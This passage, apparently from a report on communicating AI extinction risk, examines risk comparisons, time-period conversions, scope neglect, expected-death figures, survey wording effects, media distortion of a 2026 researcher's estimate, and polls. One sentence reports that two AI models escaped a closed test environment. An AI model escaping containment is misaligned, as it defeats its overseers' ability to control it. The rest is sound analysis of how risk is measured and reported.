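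People can make the same mistake with AI estimates. A campaigner who says that AI is more likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity is comparing a judgment with a frequency that astronomers can estimate from craters and telescope surveys, which makes the judgment seem more authoritative. After 1979, the regulator's staff could compare reactors with other hazards only if they also showed how wide the uncertainty was and mentioned how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below anything experience can confirm. For AI, the second requirement would matter most for claims that the risk is only one in a million.

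### Comparisons that make people angry

Accurate comparisons can also backfire. Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) advised managers of chemical plants on talking to their neighbours in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*. In the chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, they ranked comparisons by how likely people were to accept them. Comparisons of a risk with itself at another time, with an official standard, or with somebody else's estimate of it rank highest. Comparisons of the risk of acting with the risk of not acting rank second. Comparisons of unrelated risks rank last, and the classic example is a manager telling a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than driving to the meeting.

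Driving may well be more dangerous than a chemical plant's emissions. But the comparison implies that the emissions must be acceptable because they are the smaller risk, and that people who drive have no right to object to them. Drivers choose their risk and have some control over it, while the plant's neighbours do not. Covello and colleagues thought it was at least as bad to tell mothers that the emissions were safer than the natural toxins in their children's peanut butter.

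They based the ranking on experience. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* by asking four groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's own example statements, and the judgments did not follow the ranking. Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had helped to write the manual, concluded in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* that people who write risk messages can't predict how others will read them and should test them first. Sandman later conceded that research had not borne out all of the manual's conclusions, but he still stood by its warning about the worst comparisons.

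That warning applies to anyone who answers worries about AI by pointing out that people accept the risk of driving. The top of the ranking is more useful for AI, though less certain. It supports putting the superforecasters' 1 in 260 beside Hinton's 10% to 20%. Both are estimates of roughly the same danger, and comparing them doesn't tell readers how much of it to accept.

### Boarding the plane

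The best-known comparison for AI risk comes from a 2023 *New York Times* essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They asked readers whether they would still board a plane if half of the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board.

Hardly anybody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, so the analogy helps people who might shrug at "10%" in a newspaper see how high that chance of death is. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes a similar comparison with real flights. He assumes about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly 1 accident in 10 million flights. A plane with a 10% chance of crashing would be about a million times as dangerous. Price suggests 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable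 risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even the risk estimated by the superforecasters is nearly 40,000 times that limit.

The plane analogy assumes that each person can opt out of the risk, as a passenger can by refusing to board. With AI, a few companies and governments decide, and everyone else is exposed to the risk whether or not they agree. This arguably makes the real situation worse than the imaginary one. It also means that "would you get on?" is the wrong question for voters, who have to decide which rules to support when other countries may develop the technology anyway.

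Staying at the airport is also perfectly safe, and an ordinary flight is worth little compared with a life. If either condition changes, the answer can change. Someone with a 20% chance of dying without treatment abroad would improve their odds by taking a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. People who expect AI to cure deadly diseases, or to prevent some other disaster, think humanity is more like that patient. Opponents can reply that most people aren't dying and could wait for a safer plane. The analogy doesn't settle this dispute, because only one of its options carries a risk of ruin. That kind of choice made people cautious in Perfors and Van Dam's experiments.

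The analogy is weakest in comparing AI researchers to aircraft engineers, who can test engines and wings until they break and have the records of millions of earlier flights. AI researchers have nothing comparable. "Half" is also out of date. In the larger survey published in 2024, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Price prefers the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Over the whole program, two of 135 shuttle missions were lost, or about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate. Nobody could have run enough launches to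 settle the matter in advance, and Price argues that decision-makers often have no choice but to work with such rough probabilities.

*Challenger* seems the more honest comparison for AI, because it includes experts whose estimates differed by a factor of a thousand and a figure based on judgment. But its outcome is known, and people choose such stories because the warning turned out to be right. Price also acknowledges that the shuttle's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, so they had a kind of expertise that nobody has about future AI.

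### Per year, per decade, per century

"A 10% risk" means something very different for a decade than for a century. If the chance is the same every year and P is the total over n years, the yearly chance p is:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance of catastrophe over a century means a yearly chance of 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 1 in 950. A 10% chance over a decade means about 1 in 95 a year.

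| Stated risk | Per year | Per decade | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a century | 1 in 950 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10% a decade | 1 in 95 | 10% | 65% |
| 1% a year | 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% |

Multiplying the risk per period by the number of periods works well enough while the total stays small, but it fails over a long time. A 10% risk in each of ten decades doesn't add up to certainty, because the catastrophe can only happen in a later decade if it hasn't happened in an earlier one.

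People find it hard to estimate how small risks add up over time, and stating the total changes how they react. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues describe research in which people were more willing to wear seat belts when told they had a one-third chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving than when told the chance was 0.00001 per trip. The two figures are consistent if a person makes about 40,000 trips, or roughly two a day. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people who were told only that a trip carried a 0.00000025 chance of death said they wouldn't wear a seat belt.

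The same review reports that managers take an earthquake more seriously if they hear that the chance is 1 in 4 over the 25-year life of a factory than if they hear 1 in 100 a year. (With a constant yearly chance the exact total is 22%, so the longer version gets a little help from rounding.)

A homeowner who ignores a 1% yearly chance of a flood may take seriously a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this effect in six experiments in which people's choices had real financial consequences. People who saw the total probability for a longer period more often accepted a certain small loss, such as an insurance premium, to avoid a possible large one.

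They also asked whether people respond to the length of the period or only to the total probability. A 26% chance over 30 years reflects a yearly risk almost seven times as high as 26% over 200 years, but a reader who looks only at the percentage will treat them alike. The total probability strongly influenced people's responses, but longer periods made them less sensitive to it. A figure for AI risk over a whole century may therefore raise less concern than its size would suggest.

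A constant yearly rate describes flood risk much better than AI risk. Somebody who gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 may expect most of the danger while companies are first building systems more capable than people. If they assign 8 of those 10 percentage points to the years from 2027 to 2040 and the other 2 to the rest of the century, their yearly risk is about 1 in 170 in the first period and 1 in 2,700 in the second. Spreading the risk evenly gives about 1 in 700 a year, which understates the early risk and overstates the later risk, each by a factor of about four.

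A river can flood in any year, whatever happened the year before, but much of the doubt about AI concerns a single fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether people can keep control of a system much more capable than they are. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that such systems would prove uncontrollable and soon fatal, that chance applies once rather than every year, so waiting another century wouldn't raise it much. If the systems arrived and several years passed safely, the estimate should fall.

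Converting an AI estimate to a yearly rate is still useful for comparing it with regulators' limits, but communicators shouldn't present the result as the forecaster's belief about next year. The obvious choice is the period in the original estimate, and communicators shouldn't switch to another because it gives a more impressive number. If the forecaster has also said when the danger is greatest, a minister deciding this year's budget needs to know that too.

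### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Scope neglect is the tendency to value preventing a small loss almost as much as preventing a very large one. The standard example comes from Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*. They asked separate groups how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. On average, people offered $80 when told this would save 2,000 birds a year, $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000.

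One explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Another is that they treat the payment as a donation to a good cause and give what they would normally give. Low evaluability would also produce the result, since each group saw only one number and few people know whether 20,000 is many birds. The survey's wording also encouraged people to think the numbers were small, because it described all three as about 2% of the bird population or less.

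Exxon, which faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, funded the study and stood to gain if surveys of this kind looked unreliable. When Richard Carson reviewed such tests in 1997, he found that most of them did detect people offering more to prevent a larger loss. But someone who offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds would still count as offering more. The bird study, where the offers stayed flat, is probably an extreme case of a common pattern in which offers rise much less than the size of the loss.

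People show a similar insensitivity to human deaths. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, called it psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. Each extra death seems to matter less as the total rises, just as a candle makes less difference in a bright room than in a dark one. In one of their experiments, people valued clean water that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another, people said how many lives a medical programme would have to save to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

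These people seem to have responded partly to the share of lives saved, much as people did when judging the airport equipment. This matters for extinction, the only disaster in which the share of lives lost is 100%. "Everyone" may well mean more to readers than "8.2 billion people", and they can understand it without knowing the world's population.

Efforts to correct scope neglect have had little success. Fundraisers sometimes ask donors what they would give to help one person before asking about a larger group, hoping the second answer will build on the first. Maier, Caviola and colleagues tested versions of this technique in *Investigating (Sequential) Unit Asking* (2023), but none made donations properly sensitive to the number of people in need.

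### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Some philosophers argue that extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether the public agrees. It described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Nearly everyone can rank these, so the study asked whether the difference in badness is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who choose the latter regard extinction as uniquely bad, since they judge losing the last 20% of humanity to be worse than losing the first 80%.

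Only about 23% of the British participants who saw the basic version chose it. Other groups saw altered versions:

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% |
| People become sterile and nobody dies | 47% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Reminder, and survivors would go on to an extremely good future | 77% |

People evidently can see extinction as a special kind of loss. When a scenario involves human deaths, they focus mostly on the deaths. When humans are sterilised instead, nobody is killed but the species still ends, and twice as many people recognise that special loss. An American sample showed a similar pattern.

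Whether people who will never exist can lose anything is a moral question. Someone can understand extinction and still care mostly about the people it would kill, so the 23% doesn't measure ignorance. The last version in the table also promises a wonderful future, which changes what is at stake, so the jump to 77% doesn't show that the other participants had simply forgotten something. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2023) found in *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* that lay people give priority to preventing extinction, though not above all other social problems.

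This suggests that many listeners will react similarly to "AI could kill most of humanity" and "AI could kill all of humanity". A forecaster may consider the first much more likely than the second, so a communicator who uses the phrases interchangeably could badly misstate the probability without the audience noticing. Reminding people about future generations would make them see the difference, but it would also steer them towards one side of a philosophical dispute, which is fair in an argument but inappropriate in a neutral briefing.

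### Forty-one million expected deaths

If there is a 1 in 200 chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is:

8,200,000,000 × 1/200 = 41,000,000

"Expected" here is a technical term for an average weighted by probability. If one of 200 worlds facing this risk lost its whole population, the deaths would average 41 million per world.

The best argument for showing people this figure is that 0.5% looks negligible until they see how much harm it can represent. The figure also allows comparisons with other public spending. A treaty that cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.3% would save 16.4 million lives in expectation, which an official could compare with a vaccination programme. Price defends the underlying principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Sunstein makes a related point about ordinary hazards.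 One person might sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a regulator shouldn't if 200 million people face it, since that means about 400 deaths.

But Sunstein's 400 is a forecast, unlike the 41 million. If 200 million people face separate risks of that size, the number of deaths will almost certainly fall between 340 and 460. With extinction, the number is either zero or 8.2 billion, so it won't be 41 million. A reader who skims the sentence could easily take the figure as a prediction of a disaster about half as deadly as the Second World War.

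The figure is also only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. Hinton's lower estimate of 10% gives 820 million expected deaths, the superforecasters' 1 in 260 gives about 32 million, and one in a million gives 8,200. Multiplying by the world population makes a disagreement about an uncertain probability look like a disagreement about the number of deaths.

Another objection is that expected values let tiny probabilities dominate every decision. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a minuscule chance of honesty seems to justify handing it over. One response is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, though the threshold is difficult to choose. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes rounding down small objective chances, as in a fair lottery,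 from rounding down small degrees of belief that reflect doubt about how the world works. AI estimates are of the second kind. Price replies that the mugging objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. That is true of 1 in 200, but the reply wouldn't support an argument based on a probability of one in a billion.

The calculation also leaves out whatever makes extinction different from other catastrophes. Measured by expected deaths, a 1 in 200 chance of losing everyone is as bad as a 1 in 160 chance of losing 80% of humanity. People who care about future generations will think this badly understates how bad extinction is, while most participants in the basic version of Schubert's study might find it reasonable.

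The figure may also fail to impress people. The bird and refugee studies suggest that 41 million would feel much like 4 million to someone who saw only one of the two numbers. The figure can even make the risk seem smaller, because 41 million deaths spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100 come to about 550,000 a year, less than half the annual number of road deaths worldwide.

Expected deaths therefore seem most suitable for officials and analysts who already use expected values to compare programmes, provided they also see the range of estimates. For lay readers, it is probably better to keep the probability separate from the death toll and say that there is an estimated 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance that everyone dies. If the 41 million figure has to appear, the next sentence should explain that it is an average and that no one expects 41 million people to die.

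## Surveys: how the question changes the estimate of AI risk

The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. By comparison, the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 260 is only 260 times smaller than certainty. A survey figure on AI risk is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the question was asked.

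### Where the expert figures come from

The superforecasters' 1 in 260, or 0.38%, comes from the same Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median among its AI specialists was 3%. Both figures are for extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The institute also asked about AI catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The medians for that question were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI specialists. Participants had incentives to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words, but the two groups never converged.

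The results appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, but they are historical. The forecasters finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The 3% estimate is also a poor guide to what AI scientists in general believed. Only 32 of the tournament's 80 experts specialised in AI, and the institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out.

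*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed a much larger group in late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, and their mean was 16.2%. Five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would have the same median and mean. A campaigner can therefore quote "16%" and a sceptic "5%" without either misreporting the survey.

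Other researchers in the same survey were asked a different question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming the mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A further group answered the original question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was 5%, the same as without the limit.

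| Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | 10% |

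More recent estimates look higher, but they are for catastrophic harm, a much broader category than extinction. Scribner prints a chart from a 2026 survey of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. Assuming that companies carry on as they are, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% from false information. These figures can't be added to get a total risk, because one disaster could involve both a cyberattack and false information.

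### 2% or 1 in 30 million

Before asking people to give a probability as "1 in X", the Forecasting Research Institute showed them ten examples to give them a feel for the scale. These included the 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning in a lifetime, and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as 1 in X | Ratio |
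|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Taken literally, the second set of answers implies that extinction from AI is a third as likely as a given baby becoming president. If 8.2 billion people are at risk, a 2% chance of extinction means 164 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

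AI's share of the estimated risk hardly changed, though. The median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first survey and half in the second. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the result suggests that people have a steadier sense of how AI compares with other threats than of how likely each threat is.

The institute changed both the unit and the examples, so these two surveys can't show which change mattered. The unit may have mattered because people mostly see percentages in election forecasts and weather reports, where the numbers tend to fall between 5 and 95, and an answer below 1% requires a decimal or a zero. "1 in X" is familiar from lotteries, and adding another zero takes only a keystroke. The examples may have mattered because a list that runs to 1 in 10 million makes answers in the millions look normal. Someone who thinks extinction is less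 likely than being struck by lightning also has to write a number above 300,000. The respondents had already answered the percentage question, so the order could also have had an effect.

Separating the unit from the examples would take four groups of new participants, assigned at random:

| | No examples | The same ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percent | As in the first survey | Missing |
| 1 in X | Missing | As in the follow-up |

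If the group with percentages and examples still answered about 2%, while the group with "1 in X" and no examples gave odds of 1 in tens of millions, the unit would be responsible for the tiny answers. The opposite pattern would point to the examples. If both groups stayed near 2%, the tiny answers would depend on combining the unit with the examples. Two more groups could see examples of common events only, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die, with one group using "1 in X" and the other percentages. The analysis would have to use medians or logarithms, because the ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is about 1%, and it would be nearly the same if the second answer were 1 in a million.

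Surveys could also show people their answer in the other unit and let them change it. Someone who typed 2% and then saw "1 in 50" might keep that answer or might want to change it.

This result is consistent with the finding that readers see a risk as larger in the 1-in-X format, if people pick a number to match a feeling. Somebody who feels that extinction is nearly impossible, and finds "1 in 1,000" alarming, will keep adding zeros to the X until the risk feels small enough. But the shift in readers' ratings, even at its largest, seems too small to explain a factor of 600,000 unless the examples also contributed a lot.

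Superforecasters and AI researchers might also give much lower estimates when asked for them as "1 in X", but the tournament didn't test this. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them than on the public, because many of the experts already had a number in mind and superforecasters are good at working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a hundredth the size of the public's would change estimates by a factor of 6,000. Until someone runs the experiment, communicators shouldn't tell a minister that the public "already believes" in a 2% risk of extinction, or that it considers the risk negligible.

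### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Smaller changes to a questionnaire also matter. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, causes extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%.

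Before reading anything, people who had answer buttons gave substantially lower estimates than people who didn't. Two of the buttons were "less than 1%" and "1–5%", and AI Impacts suspects that seeing them made low answers feel acceptable. The questionnaire at Soares's Harvard talk may have had the opposite effect, because its lowest option was "Under 5%".

People who used the slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, than people who used buttons or text boxes. AI Impacts points out that it is hard to hit the same spot twice on a slider, so some of these changes probably came from imprecise dragging. A researcher testing whether a message worked could mistake this noise for persuasion.

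In AI Impacts' first round, the arguments for AI risk came with counterarguments listed underneath. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who became less worried called the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. The two versions ran in different rounds, so this was not a randomised comparison, and the gap between 20% and 15% is close to what chance could produce. A balanced briefing on AI risk will normally include counterarguments, and if the first-round pattern holds, its readers may come away less worried than they started.

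AI Impacts also included a control text, which had the same introduction as the others but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music. It ranked third worst at raising estimates of AI risk but third best on how compelling people found it. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Answers like these make it doubtful that the question "how compelling was this?" measures much.

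The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates. A reader commenting on the write-up offered a simple explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of how likely experts consider extinction, while the median participant had started at 11%. Someone who trusts the experts and starts above their figure should lower their estimate. If so, the argument informed participants even though it didn't persuade them that the risk was higher. Its last place could also be due to chance, since only about 45 people read each argument.

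Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found similarly lopsided answers when it polled American adults in 2023. The most common answer for the risk of extinction from AI was 1%, while the median was near 15%. This happens when many people choose the same small number and everyone else's answers are spread across the rest of the scale. A journalist could accurately report either that Americans most often put the risk at 1% or that half of them put it at about 15% or more, and the two reports would give readers very different impressions of public opinion. A histogram would show both the cluster at 1% and the spread of the other answers. Some of the people who answered 1% may have meant one in a million, since 1 is the smallest whole number above zero.

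### "More than 10% within the next decade"

News coverage can change an estimate even when the forecaster chose the wording. The AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

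Hubinger's sentence has the parts an estimate needs. The outcome is the death of all humans, the period is ten years, and "personally" shows whose estimate it is. But the ">" gives only a lower bound of 10%, so Hubinger might have meant 11% or 60%.

Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and the estimate spread with it. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) kept the ten-year period but dropped "more than" from the headline, which turned a lower bound into a best guess. The summary under the headline added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger's sentence doesn't contain. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" in its headline but left out the period. It also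 combined "chance" with "could", so a literal reader might wonder whether the 10% applies to extinction or only to the possibility of extinction.

The worst version was the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. It dropped the inequality from the estimate, moved the deadline to 2030 and credited the number to Coxon, whose post gave no number. Chen's summary below the headline correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger and gives the period as a decade. The confusion probably comes from the word "decade", which Coxon used to mean the 2020s and Hubinger used to mean the ten years to September 2036.

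Changing the date in a risk estimate matters as much as changing the probability. If a 10% risk over ten years were spread evenly, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubled the estimate for that period.

Other outlets reported the estimate more carefully. Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger's sentence in full. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* said that the estimate was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, and The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* noted that it covered a longer period than Coxon's warning. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, referred to a broader outcome, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", but gave no probability. Marks was also writing in a personal capacity, so "Anthropic says 10%" would misrepresent all of them.

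Forecasters can't stop editors from trimming their statements, but some wordings keep their meaning better when trimmed. "More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036" keeps the probability, outcome and deadline together, and replaces the ambiguous decade with a date. It is hard to define terms in a social media post, and this post reached more people than any report on the subject could.

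### The polls that followed

Within a week, Politico commissioned a poll from Public First, which questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described these ratings of risk as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described them as terror.

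Calling respondents "terrified" is unjustified, because people can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it. "Moderate" has no number attached, so an AI researcher who puts the risk at 5% might choose it because 5% is a lot for extinction, or choose "very small" because 5% is a low number. Landymore puts the share of answers from "very small" to none at 22%. The options also mix two scales, since "almost certain" describes only how likely something is, while "significant" can also describe how bad it would be.

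CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That description also covers harms far short of extinction, such as an injury caused by a runaway delivery robot, so the result is weak evidence of concern about extinction. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

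Earlier polls used still other wording. In November 2023, YouGov asked 1,989 American adults about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI...*, 2023). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* finished three months before Coxon resigned.

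| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, November 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

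How much belief in the danger changed between June and September depends on which of Politico's answers count as "likely". The table's 36-point rise, from 27% to 63%, counts "almost certain", "significant" and "moderate". Without "moderate", the rise is 10 points, and if only "almost certain" counts, belief fell by 10 points. The polls also covered different populations, registered voters in June and all adults in Politico's.

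Questions about concern can also be ambiguous, as a comment under the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out about YouGov's wording. "How concerned are you?" can mean how worried people are, given how unlikely the event is. Some people may instead take it to mean how bad the event would be, in which case almost everyone should be very concerned. People also don't seem to interpret these questions very strictly. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, which includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, 41% were concerned, slightly fewer than had been concerned about AI alone in 2023.

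The best evidence of changing opinion comes from questions that a pollster has repeated word for word. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a real shift, almost entirely among liberals. Their concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. But the two readings are three years apart, and YouGov had already found concern rising during 2025. Attitudes to AI were also becoming more negative in general. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% the previous April.

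Quinnipiac did ask one question both before and after the September episode, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. This doesn't show that the warnings had no effect on beliefs about extinction, because a person can expect AI to be useful at work next year and dangerous to humanity later. Measuring that effect would have required asking similar samples the same extinction question in the last week of August and again in mid-September. Even then, the change would also reflect everything else that happened in those weeks.

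Few people rank AI among their top issues, even if they think extinction is likely. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but didn't name AI, and they made up over 90% of those who called it likely. Jain writes in the title that they "don't care", which is possible. They may also think that extinction is centuries away, that no politician can prevent it, or that "likely" was a harmless answer to give a pollster. The last explanation is hard to rule out, because the graduates' answers moved from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

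Answer options also affect what the public seems to want from governments. When Politico offered a choice between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted to slow development and 30% wanted to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS also found a majority for slowing AI but not stopping it. An official who saw only Politico's result might think that half the country wants a halt, but many of those people may have chosen a pause because the poll offered nothing milder.

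### What politicians did next

The warnings, polls and political reactions came close together, though the timing alone does not establish a link. Fortune (2026) reported that in the week of Coxon's resignation, the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. A few days later Dario Amodei published an essay urging American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. On 16 September, the day Politico published its poll, Common Dreams quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, with mandatory safeguards and testing. President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction and opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

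*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported by 8 October that 64% of Americans held that view and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A truck driver quoted in the story was mainly worried about losing work to self-driving lorries.

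None of this shows that anyone acted because of a probability estimate. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. In July, more than 1,100 employees of these companies had asked the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Politicians in September were therefore responding to real incidents and to pressure from inside the industry, with midterm elections weeks away. Hubinger's 10% estimate may have mattered a great deal, or may have given journalists a convenient headline for a story already under way.

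## Trials of messages about AI catastrophe

Researchers can measure how much a warning about AI changes people's minds by showing it to some people and not to others, and a few have done so. They can't measure this from the events of September 2026, because everyone heard the same news at about the same time. Other researchers have questioned the same people before and after a warning, or asked which of several messages people found most compelling. Most of these researchers wanted to know what raises concern, so they learned little about whether readers had understood a probability.

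### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, were not trying to persuade anyone. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

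Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

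These are the effects of the extinction headlines, compared with no headlines:

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
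| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

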